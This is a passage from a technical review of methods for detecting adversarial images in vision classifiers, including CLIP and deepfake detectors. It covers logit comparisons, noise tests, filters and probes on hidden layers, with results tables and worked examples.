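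Li and colleagues propose that shared supporting classes explain the transfer. They measured the overlap between attacks with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical frequency distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The coefficient was 0.97 for PGD and MIM, 0.92 for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, 0.90 for PGD and DeepFool, and 0.86 for PGD and Carlini–Wagner. This order is plausible, but the coefficient is the same in both directions, so it alone can't explain why transfer differs by direction. A PGD corrector recovered 54.5% of DeepFool images, while a DeepFool corrector recovered no PGD images.

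Li and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and changed only the attack, and in the worst cases a working corrector failed completely. This matters for Introspection-Net too, because its training data included BIM, FGSM and DeepFool, so its high scores don't show how it would handle an attack that stops at a different point.

### Adding a second classifier

A detector can rely less on the details of an attack by comparing two classifiers. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) combines the logits of an ordinary network with those of a network built to resist attacks. The two networks should mostly agree on a natural image, but their logits should differ if an attack has fooled only the ordinary one.

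Both networks were ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10. The robust one classifies images after the system divides them into blocks and uses a secret key to shuffle the values within each block. The detector receives the ten logits from each network. Osakabe and colleagues chose logits over softmax probabilities because probabilities are constrained to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They didn't test probabilities, so their results don't show whether logits worked better.

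The detector was trained on 8,000 natural images and 8,000 attacked versions. It was compared with an earlier detector by Lee and colleagues, which measures how far an image's hidden activations lie from those typical of each class. JSMA, one of the attacks, changes only a limited share of the pixels.

| Attack | Ordinary network's accuracy | Robust network's accuracy | AUROC, Lee and colleagues | AUROC, two classifiers |
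|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.7% | 81.2% | 99.4% | 80.5% |
| PGD | 10.0% | 88.2% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10.0% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 95.2% |
| JSMA | 10.4% | 74.3% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

The combined detector was weakest against FGSM because the ordinary network still classified more than half of the FGSM images correctly, so the two networks often agreed. Osakabe and colleagues attacked 2,000 test images and tested the detector on 2,000 results, so they apparently counted failed attacks as adversarial. Aigrain and Detyniecki had removed such images. Missing a failed attack lowers the detector's AUROC as much as missing a successful one, although it is a less serious mistake.

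The detector transferred to new attacks much better than Li and colleagues' correctors did. After training only on Carlini–Wagner images, it correctly sorted 96.1% of natural and PGD images and 94.0% of natural and JSMA images. On FGSM, its accuracy was only 55.3%, little better than chance. Detection is easier than recovering one class out of 1,000, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, disagreement between classifiers is a common sign of successful attacks, whether they stop at the boundary or far beyond it.

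*Learning to Verify* also adds a second network, but its detector uses only a softmax probability, not logits. The second network, or verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give attacked images their original labels. The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability the verifier gives the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97.

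Resistance to attacks usually lowers a classifier's accuracy on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier classified 85.7% of natural images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the original classifier. Because the verifier misclassifies about 14% of natural images, flagging every disagreement between the two would cause many false alarms. The thresholds are meant to flag only 5% of natural images, so they must leave many disagreements unflagged.

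### Similarity to many text prompts

A classifier with ten classes produces only ten logits, but CLIP can produce as many as a user wants. It converts an image and a text description into vectors and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. To classify an image, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and uses the cosines, multiplied by a constant, as logits. The user can get more scores by adding prompts, including prompts for things that aren't among the classes.

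*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attacker who changes CLIP's answer from "dog" to "ship" has to move the image's vector, which also changes its similarity to prompts the attack doesn't use. The detector summarises the 70 similarity scores as 43 numbers and passes them to a small network.

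Of these numbers, 28 describe the categories, with four statistics for each. Others measure how far the scores for the two strongest categories are from those of natural images. A further group uses a graph that links each prompt to the prompts closest to it in meaning. If $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$, the graph energy is

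$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

The energy is low when related prompts have similar scores. Two prompts with a link of 0.9 and scores of 0.25 and 0.24 add 0.00009 to the energy. If an attack lowers the second score to 0.15, they add 0.009, a hundred times as much. The last group of features measures how the scores change after a slight shift, blur or contrast change to the image.

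The tests covered three datasets, three versions of CLIP and five attacks on CLIP itself. Detectors trained separately for each attack had AUROCs from 91.0% to 99.95%, with the lowest for AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Detectors trained only on PGD images had AUROCs from 90.1% to 99.8% on the other four attacks. Their weakest results were for the Carlini–Wagner attack (90.4% in one case) and Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing each pixel's value directly.

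This is far better transfer than Li and colleagues' 10.3% from PGD to Carlini–Wagner, but the tests differed in two ways. Li and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0, so the attack only had to reach the boundary, while the CLIP tests used $\kappa = 10$, which pushes the image well into the wrong class and makes it more like a PGD image. The CLIP detectors also had to recognise an attack rather than name the original class.

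Softmax confidence detected adversarial images poorly in some tests and well in others. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, its AUROC was 65.9–73.0% on CIFAR-10, 58.3–74.2% on STL-10 (another ten-class dataset), and 98.8–99.98% on Tiny-ImageNet. It outperformed the 43-number detector in six of the 45 combinations, all six on Tiny-ImageNet, even though that detector was trained on the attack being tested.

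In an ablation on PGD images from CIFAR-10, the category features alone caught 74.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the graph features raised this to 84.0%, and the full set reached 92.9%. The best single addition was the group that needs altered copies of the image, which raised detection from 74.1% to 88.3%. These copies also slow the detector, which took 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13 for a version that uses only the original image and 6 for softmax confidence.

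### Using CLIP to watch another classifier

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to detect attacks on other classifiers. Its detector, A4D, needs no access to the classifier under attack. It compares each image with ten prompts that describe tampering, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with high-frequency noise".

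Setting up A4D requires only 200 natural images. For each prompt, it records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity over these images and uses them to standardise later scores. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the ten standardised scores that varies most among the natural images. A new image's suspicion score is $\tilde u \cdot v_1$, where $\tilde u$ holds its ten standardised scores and $v_1$ holds the weights. With only two prompts, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and standardised scores of 2 and 1 would give a suspicion score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

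The table gives the AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet for attacks on four classifiers. Square is the gradient-free random search mentioned earlier.

| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | BIM | Square | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 93.6% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 94.7% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 78.6% | 77.3% |
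| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8% | 95.4% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 63.5% | 62.8% |

A4D never trains on adversarial images, but they did influence its design. Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand according to how well they worked on validation images. They also chose the principal component over a simple mean, minimum or maximum because it separated attacked validation images best. Prompt wording matters a great deal, since "A noisy image" hardly separated natural from adversarial images, while "An image with noise" is among the ten prompts.

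Much of what A4D detects seems to be noise in the pixels. A standard method that estimates noise with wavelets, without any neural network, also scored 99.6% for FGSM on the Wide ResNet and 97.4% for PGD. The wavelet method was no better than chance for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, so CLIP does help detect those attacks. A4D ignores the attacked classifier's output, so its success doesn't show whether that classifier's logits reveal an attack.

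Krakover and colleagues attribute the weak results for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner to the shape of the perturbations. FGSM, PGD and BIM produce perturbations that look like random noise, which CLIP responds to, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations tend to follow edges already in the image. A comparison of the edges in each perturbation with those in the original image supports this. Perturbation size could also matter, since the other attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Comparing the attacks at equal perturbation sizes would separate the two explanations.

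## How do the logits respond when the image is disturbed?

Even if an adversarial image has ordinary-looking logits, they may change unusually when the image is disturbed slightly, for example by random noise. Roth and colleagues' detector compares an image's logits with and without added noise, and flags the image if the noise shifts them towards another class more than it normally would.

### The noise test

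Suppose that the network classifies an image $x$ as class $a$. For every other class $c$, the detector uses the logit difference $d_c(x) = z_c(x) - z_a(x)$, which is negative because $a$ has the largest logit. The test has four steps:

1. Add random noise $\eta$ to the image many times, and record how much each difference changes: $g_c(x, \eta) = d_c(x+\eta) - d_c(x)$.
2. Average these changes over all noisy copies.
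3. Subtract the average change $\mu_{a,c}$ for natural training images of class $a$, and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_{a,c}$ of those changes.
4. Flag the image if the result reaches the threshold $\tau_{a,c}$ for at least one class $c$.

The third step is needed because noise affects some pairs of classes more than others. Each ordered pair has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold, which makes 90 sets of values for ten classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

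In this example, the network classifies an image as a cat, and the detector adds noise four times:

| | "Dog" minus "cat" | "Ship" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | −3.0 | −11.0 |
| With noise | −2.0, −1.4, −2.2, −1.6 | −9.7, −10.5, −9.3, −10.1 |
| Average change | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Mean change for natural cats | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Standard deviation for natural cats | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Standardised change | 4.0 | 1.2 |
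| Threshold | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The logits for "dog" and "ship" gain about equally on the logit for "cat", but only the gain for "dog" is unusual. The detector therefore flags the image and identifies "dog" as the likely original class. The network still classifies all four noisy copies as "cat", so a detector that only checked whether the predicted class changed would miss this attack.

Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths. They made 256 noisy copies for each combination of type and strength, ran a separate test on each set, and took a majority vote. This is slow because the network has to classify every copy. Using only the best combination and fewer copies was about ten times faster, without a large drop in performance.

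The test uses only differences between logits, so accurate log-probabilities would work just as well. Softmax confidence alone would often miss the change because it saturates.

### Why the original class gains

The constants in the logit formula cancel when we compare an image with its noisy copy, so the change in a logit difference is

$$g_c(x,\eta) = (w_c - w_a) \cdot \big(\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\big)$$

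Only movement of the feature vector along $w_c - w_a$ changes the gap between the logits of classes $c$ and $a$, whether or not an attacker causes it. Suppose there are two features, and the wrong class's weight vector minus the correct class's is (3, 4). Moving the features by (1.2, 1.6), in the same direction, raises the wrong class's lead by 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Moving them equally far at a right angle, by (−1.6, 1.2), doesn't change the lead. An attacker who could set the features directly would therefore move them along the weight difference.

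Attackers can change only the pixels, but gradient attacks come close to moving the features directly along the difference between two classes' weight vectors. When the correct class has nearly all the probability, the gradient of a targeted attack's cross-entropy with respect to the features is close to the correct class's weight vector minus the target's. Descending this gradient pushes the features towards the target class. The attack converts this push into pixel changes by multiplying it by the transpose of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Roth and colleagues point out that engineers use the same method to calculate how a robot arm's joints should turn to move its hand towards a chosen point.

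Their measurements on CIFAR-10 support this account. Adversarial perturbations moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size did, and in a direction much better aligned with the weight difference between the correct and the wrong class.

This explains the direction of the attack, but doesn't prove that noise will partly reverse it. Roth and colleagues conjecture that it does because the perturbation is fitted too closely to one particular image. Adding noise to an attacked image gives the same result as adding the perturbation to a noisy natural image:

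$$(x + \delta) + \eta = (x + \eta) + \delta$$

The attacker optimised $\delta$ for $x$, not for the noisy version $x + \eta$, so $\delta$ may push the features less far once noise is added. If the attack raised the wrong class's logit by 10 relative to the original class's, and noise undoes a tenth of that, the original class regains 1. A natural image has no such push to undo, so noise shouldn't consistently shift the logits towards one class.

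Roth and colleagues plotted the average probability of the original class on planes through the natural and the attacked image. One axis followed the adversarial perturbation, and the other followed a random direction perpendicular to it. The attacked image lay in a cone-shaped region, which they call an *adversarial cone*, where the original class had a low probability. The probability was higher on both sides of the cone. Random noise mostly moves an image sideways, so it moves an attacked image towards the region where the original class is more likely.

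The original class is also by far the closest alternative in pixel space. For PGD with a limit of 8 grey levels, the distance from an attacked image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. Adding noise alone raised the original class's probability faster than that of any other competing class, but generally not enough to restore the correct answer.

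### Detection rates

Roth and colleagues tested the detector on PGD images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet, which was just enough to fool the networks on most images.

| Dataset | Network | Natural images flagged | PGD images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 0.2% | 99.1% |
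| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

If 1,000 of a million images were adversarial, the detector for the wide residual network would catch 991 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 natural images, so about one alarm in three would be correct. The detection rate stayed nearly constant from 10 to 1,000 PGD steps.

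For the seven-layer network, the detector also caught 96.1% of PGD images with an $L_2$ limit, at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner images, at a false positive rate of 4.8%. The thresholds in these two tests allowed a false positive rate of up to 5% instead of 1%, so the Carlini–Wagner result is weaker than the detection rate alone suggests. An attacker who planned for the noise reduced detection further, to 71.4% for the wide residual network.

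For their published results, Roth and colleagues chose the test's thresholds using held-out attacked images as well as natural ones, although they describe the test as independent of the attack. They calculated the means and standard deviations from natural images only. The detector therefore relies much less on examples of attacks than a network trained on them, such as Introspection-Net.

An earlier detector, feature squeezing, compares the network's predictions for an image with its predictions for a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colour levels. Roth and colleagues cite published CIFAR-10 results in which it caught all Carlini–Wagner images but only 55% of PGD images, at a false positive rate below 5%. Those results come from a different network, so small differences between the detectors mean little, but the gap for PGD is large.

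The noise test can also suggest the original class, as in the cat example. To improve accuracy, Roth and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the standardised changes of PGD images. With the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on PGD images from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. The seven-layer network reached 77.9% on Carlini–Wagner images, which the classifier hadn't trained on.

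### Are attacked images just close to the boundary?

Roth and colleagues measured how far images lie from the nearest class boundary, using DeepFool and an extra search to locate the boundary precisely. The average $L_2$ distance was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for natural ones. Since attacked images were slightly farther from a boundary, the test can't have detected them simply because they lie just across one, where any disturbance can push them back.

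The result makes sense for an attack that continues past the boundary. On the straight line from a natural image to its attacked version, the prediction switched to the wrong class after 43% of the distance on average, and the remaining 57% was inside the wrong class's region.

Other defences do rely on closeness to the boundary. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, try to recover the original class by attacking the image a second time. Their method uses gradients instead of random noise to lower the network's confidence in its current answer until the answer changes, then takes the new answer as the original class. It needs a separate detector to find the attacked images first, because it would eventually change the class of a natural image too.

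Random noise and a second attack both exploit the fragility of adversarial perturbations, but a second attack reverses the original perturbation much more closely. Morimoto and colleagues measured how closely using a cosine, where 1 means the two perturbations are exactly opposite. When BIM was used for both attacks on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.83. A random direction would usually score within 0.04 of zero, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

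Most of the adversarial images lay extremely close to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the first BIM attack changed an image by an average $L_2$ distance of 0.27, but the second changed the class again with a distance of only 0.0008. Across seven untargeted attacks and three datasets, the method recovered at least 91% of the original classes.

It did much worse when a targeted FGSM attack pushed the image deep into the region of an unlikely class, because the nearest boundary then often leads to a class other than the original. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 95.7% of the original classes when the target was the network's second choice, but only 27.0% for the third choice and 12.2% for the fifth. With iterative BIM, which needed a much smaller perturbation, recovery was still about 85% for the fifth choice.

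Morimoto and colleagues also describe an earlier detector, A²D, which counts the steps a second attack needs and flags an image when the number is low. It could easily fail on PGD images like those of Roth and colleagues, because natural images were on average closer to the decision boundary than attacked ones.

### When noise moves attacked images less

Studies of CLIP show that attacked images don't always react more strongly to noise. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far noise moves the feature vector relative to its length:

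$$\tau = \frac{\|\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}$$

They found that weak noise of up to 1 or 4 grey levels moved the logits of PGD images less than those of natural images, an effect they call "false stability". Only stronger noise moved the logits of the attacked images disproportionately far.

This is consistent with the noise test, because $\tau$ measures only the length of the movement, not its direction. Suppose noise moves an attacked image's features 1.0 towards the original class and 0.5 sideways, a total distance of about 1.1. If it moves a natural image's features 0.2 towards some other class and 1.5 sideways, the total is about 1.5. The attacked image moves less overall but five times as far in the direction that the noise test measures. Nobody seems to have measured both quantities on the same images.

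Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a first-order approximation, in which the change in the logits is the Jacobian multiplied by the noise. They argue that an attack leads to a point where the network responds strongly to changes in the attack's direction, and that random noise hardly ever points that way. This shows why noise is a poor substitute for an attack, but it doesn't prove that noise moves the logits less at the attacked image than at the natural one. Their measurements support false stability better than the derivation does.

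False stability is a weak detection signal. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that this signal often fails to separate natural from attacked images, particularly in datasets with many similar classes. The paper proposes comparing how far the features move at two noise strengths, 4 and 32 grey levels.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested a range of noise strengths on eight such datasets. The features of attacked images moved slightly less than those of natural images under weak noise, but much further under strong noise. Gaussian noise produced the same reversal, and strong changes to colour or geometry also moved the features of attacked images further. Their detector adds uniform noise of up to 24 grey levels once and flags the image if its features move further than a fixed threshold. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of natural images, a far higher false positive rate than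 in the tests of Roth and colleagues.

The strong-noise rule was still clearly better than the weak-noise rule. Xing and colleagues use their weak-noise rule to decide which images to repair with a counterattack that pushes the features away from their current position. With this rule, CLIP classified 61.7% of natural images and 69.7% of attacked images correctly. When Malik and colleagues replaced it with their strong-noise rule, accuracy rose to 73.2% on natural images and stayed almost the same on attacked images, at 69.6%.

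Strong noise alone can restore many of the original answers. PGD reduced CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%, and adding uniform noise of up to 48 grey levels to the attacked images raised it to 60.5%. Roth and colleagues found that noise rarely restores the original answer, but they used different networks and noise, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The difference in movement almost disappeared in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Malik and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves small, isolated regions in which an attack can place an image, and that adversarial training removes them. Whatever the reason, the signal seems to depend on a weakness of ordinary networks, so it may be less useful for detecting attacks on more robust ones.

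### When softmax is enough

Some detectors disturb the image but don't need logits. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, flip the image from left to right and compare the softmax probabilities before and after. With $p_k$ for the original and $q_k$ for the flipped image, the suspicion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

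$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If flipping an image changes the probabilities of two classes from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.93, 0.07), the score is only 0.003. If it changes them from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.30, 0.70), the score is 1.14. An attacked image can have a very high softmax confidence and still get a high score, because its flipped copy has much lower confidence in the same class.

On ImageNet, the flip score had an AUROC close to 100% for Carlini–Wagner attacks. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 made the attacks more confident and greatly weakened a detector based on softmax confidence, but not the flip score. The flip score separated ordinary errors less well. Bahat and colleagues used logits only for these errors, training a small network on the logits of several altered copies of the image.

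A detector for medical images also reads probabilities. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Their networks have a single output, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of disease:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The detector adds Gaussian noise to the image eight times and takes the median change in this probability. It flags the image if this median exceeds two standard deviations of the changes measured on natural images. It detected an average of 94.8% of attacked images across three networks, three datasets and four attacks, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs.

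These attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, which makes them easier to catch with a detector that reads probabilities. If noise lowers the logit of such an image from 0.5 to −3, the probability falls from 62% to 5%. If an attack had continued until the logit reached 20, and noise then lowered it to 12, the probability would fall by only 0.000006, even though the logit would fall by 8 instead of 3.5. The results therefore don't show how well the detector would handle attacks that continue after the diagnosis changes.

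The averages also exclude failed attacks and images that the network had misdiagnosed before the attack. For one network on chest X-rays, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska give results for all 624 test images, with a manually chosen threshold. The detector detected 86.1% of the attacked images, with a false positive rate of 3.0%. For the 429 images that the network had originally diagnosed correctly with high confidence, it detected 98.0%, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. Some of the missed images were harmless because the attack had failed to change the diagnosis.

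### Deepfake detectors and median filters

When a disturbance changes the logit a lot, a saturated confidence score can barely change. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, studied networks that distinguish real face images from fakes. An attacker can alter a fake slightly so that such a network classifies it as real. To detect these alterations, Kim and colleagues apply a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the three-by-three block around it. The suspicion score is the absolute change in the network's logit, $|z(T(x)) - z(x)|$, where $T(x)$ is the filtered image.

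In a first test of one network, the filter changed the logit by an average of 31.06 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones, a 36-fold difference. Kim and colleagues first missed it because they calculated the logits from sigmoid probabilities, which the software had clipped to avoid values of exactly 0 or 1. With that method, the average change for attacked images was only 0.30, less than for real ones.

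Clipping probabilities at 0.000001, for example, would turn every logit below −13.8 into −13.8, so a rise from −45 to −14 would disappear. The sigmoid itself loses no information, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit.

Kim and colleagues then compared six deepfake detectors that adapt the same version of CLIP to the task in different ways. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked from unattacked images by the change in the logit. The first column of results covers fakes that Kim and colleagues had made and attacked for a competition. The last column gives the range over all four kinds of image after JPEG compression at quality 80, where lower numbers mean stronger compression.

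| Deepfake detector | How it adapts CLIP | Competition fakes | Other AI-generated images | Face swaps | Altered expressions | After JPEG 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFFORT | Changes selected directions in the weights | 98% | 81% | 89% | 89% | 58–79% |
| Linear probe | Trains only a new last layer | 91% | 78% | 77% | 78% | 56–71% |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights | 61% | 75% | 76% | 78% | 44–69% |
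| GenD-CLIP | Retrains only the normalisation layers | 65% | 65% | 66% | 65% | 60–65% |
| LoRA | Adds small trainable corrections to the weights | 53% | 66% | 64% | 61% | 44–56% |
| ForAda | Adds small trainable modules | 41% | 50% | 66% | 55% | 44–65% |

Only EFFORT worked well on all four kinds of uncompressed image. Its 98% is partly due to the competition attack having targeted EFFORT, along with eleven other networks. The other three columns show results for attacks on different networks, including ForAda. ForAda's logit still gave a weak signal, so a network doesn't necessarily respond most strongly to attacks aimed at it.

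The signal was strongest in EFFORT, which changes CLIP heavily, although Kim and colleagues had expected it to be strongest in the networks that change CLIP the least. They suggest that EFFORT may modify the same directions that attacks act in, but they didn't test this. The linear probe, which leaves CLIP unchanged, did better than full fine-tuning on most of the images, as they expected, but LoRA, which trains only about 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning, did worse than both.

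JPEG compression was a serious problem throughout the study. In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors changed. A classifier trained on these 24 changes had an AUROC of 98.1%, but compressed images that had not been attacked produced nearly the same pattern. In the competition's test set, the classifier wrongly flagged 87.2% of images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, and 6.7% of those with a quality of at least 90.

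Compression also weakened the median-filter signal, probably because it removes some of the same fine detail as the filter. For face swaps, EFFORT's AUROC was 85% at quality 95, 69% at quality 80 and 47% at quality 70. Combining four filters helped at quality 80, but the AUROC for face swaps rose only from 68% to 74%. The larger five-by-five median filter became the most useful at that quality. At quality 70 and below, no combination gave a usable signal. Missed detections would matter less if such strong compression also undid the attack.

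## Are the layers before the logits misled too?

Aigrain and Detyniecki drew their conclusion about internal representations in general, using the logits as one example. The conclusion fits earlier layers better than the logits, because the logits already rank the wrong class first. Under ordinary attacks, many earlier layers still encode the original class, but this seems to be largely because the perturbation has hardly changed them yet. An attacker who targets a hidden layer can mislead it too.

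### Three meanings of "not fooled"

The statement that a layer is not fooled can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. **The layer still encodes the original class.** To test this, researchers train a simple classifier on the layer's activations for natural images and check how often it names the original class of attacked ones.
2. **The activations are unusual for the predicted class.** This requires a comparison with the activations of natural images of that class.
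3. **The activations reveal the perturbation.** Here, researchers train a classifier to recognise the perturbation itself, whatever the image shows.

A layer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one direction in an early layer separates dogs from cats. Natural dogs average 10 along it and natural cats average −10, both with a standard deviation of 5. If an attack moves a dog image from 10 to 9.5, a classifier with its threshold at 0 still labels it a dog. But the shift is only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a detector comparing attacked dogs with natural ones along this direction would have an AUROC of about 53%. In a late layer, the attack might move the image to −10. The classifier would then label it a cat, and the value would be typical of natural cats.

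Small shifts in an early layer can still reveal an attack, but only to a detector tuned to their pattern. If an attack shifts 1,000 independent directions by a tenth of a standard deviation each, always in the same pattern, such a detector can combine them into a shift of $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations. Its AUROC would be about 99%.

### How a small change grows

*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) gives a first-order account of how a perturbation passes through a network. It treats each layer as linear around the current image. If $\delta_{l-1}$ is the change in the input of layer $l$, the change in its output is roughly

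$$\delta_l \approx D_l W_l\, \delta_{l-1}$$

where $W_l$ holds the layer's weights and $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each unit's activation function. For ReLU units, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. Applying the formula layer by layer gives the change in the network's output as a product of all these matrices and the change in the pixels.

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, so the direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size. Over 20 layers, an adversarial perturbation that grows 20% per layer ends up about 38 times as long, while random noise that shrinks 5% per layer keeps only 36% of its length.

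*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) reports a contrast of this kind in a residual network for CIFAR-10. It compares FGSM perturbations with random noise of the same size on ten test images, correcting for the layers' different sizes. In the network's third stage, the effect of the noise shrank, while the effect of the adversarial perturbation rose sharply towards the end. The adversarial change there was also much better aligned with the direction that the final block stretches most.

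In other measurements, the change also tends to grow with depth, but not steadily. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares natural and attacked images at successive checkpoints in a network, using three attacks. The distance between them generally increased, but its average was lower at the eighth checkpoint than at the seventh. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, tested five networks and usually found a very large jump in the final fully connected layer. But they first passed the attacked images through a denoiser, so they measured what remained of each attack after cleaning.

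*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) adds a comparison between attacks and harmless changes to the image. It measures how far each moves the activations at every layer, and how much this movement grows from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, attacks produced growth beyond the harmless range much more often than harmless changes did. Most of the total growth often occurred at a single transition between layers.

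All these measurements compare an attacked image with its original, which a detector in use doesn't have. The detector has to compare the image's activations with those of other images, and natural images differ from one another far more than an image differs from its slightly altered copy. *A Few Large Shifts* therefore also derives scores that work without the original, using natural images as the reference.

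As the change grows, the image's activations become less like those of its original class. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified attacked images at several depths by finding the other images with the most similar activations. Accuracy fell with depth, and in deep layers the attacked images' activations lay among those of images from the wrong class.

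*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) finds much the same in the last convolutional layer. It divides an attacked image's average distance from natural images of a class by the typical distance between those images, so a normal member of the class scores about 1. Many attacked images scored above 1 for their original class. The great majority scored well below 1 for the attacker's target class, which means they were closer on average to that class's images than those images typically were to one another.

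### Classifiers on every layer

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) ran the most detailed test of whether hidden layers keep the original class. They froze a ResNet-152 adapted to CIFAR-10 and trained a separate linear classifier, or *probe*, on each layer's activations. They then attacked the network's final answer on 128 images, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, and recorded what each probe predicted.

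The attack only slightly lowered the accuracy of the probes, except on the very last layers. The probability of the attacker's target class also rose only in those layers. If an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most layers still encoded a dog.

A second experiment shows that these layers can be fooled too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes at five depths directly, using 512 images, and accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero each time. Attacks on early or middle layers mainly affected probes at similar depths. The early layers therefore kept the original class under the usual attack because it didn't target them.

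An attack can mislead a middle layer but not the later layers computed from it, probably because a probe reads only a few directions in the middle layer's activations. The attack can shift the image's activations along those directions while barely changing the others, which the later layers also use.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest using disagreement between layers as a sign that an image is adversarial. This would cause false alarms on natural images, because the early probes are less accurate than the network. An engineer would have to rely on later probes, which classify natural images more accurately but are closer to the layers that the attack misleads.

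They also pursued a harder goal, classifying attacked images correctly by combining the probes. Averaging the logits of all probes would allow one very large logit to determine the result, so they developed a rule called CrossMax. The table shows how it works with three probes and two classes, where an attack has given the last probe a huge logit for "car".

| Probe | Logits for (dog, car) | After subtracting the probe's largest logit |
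|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (6, 2) | (0, −4) |
| Middle layer | (7, 3) | (0, −4) |
| Last layer | (5, 40) | (−35, 0) |
| Combined | Mean: (6, 15), "car" | Second-highest: (0, −4), "dog" |

CrossMax also subtracts each class's largest value across the probes, which is 0 for both classes here. In the version for layers, it takes the third-highest value. Like softmax, the first subtraction removes the common level of each probe's logits. Fort and Lakshminarayanan do this on purpose because they regard that level as arbitrary and open to manipulation.

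One defense combines CrossMax with a network that takes each image as input at four resolutions with added noise. Its best version without adversarial training correctly classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images under AutoAttack.

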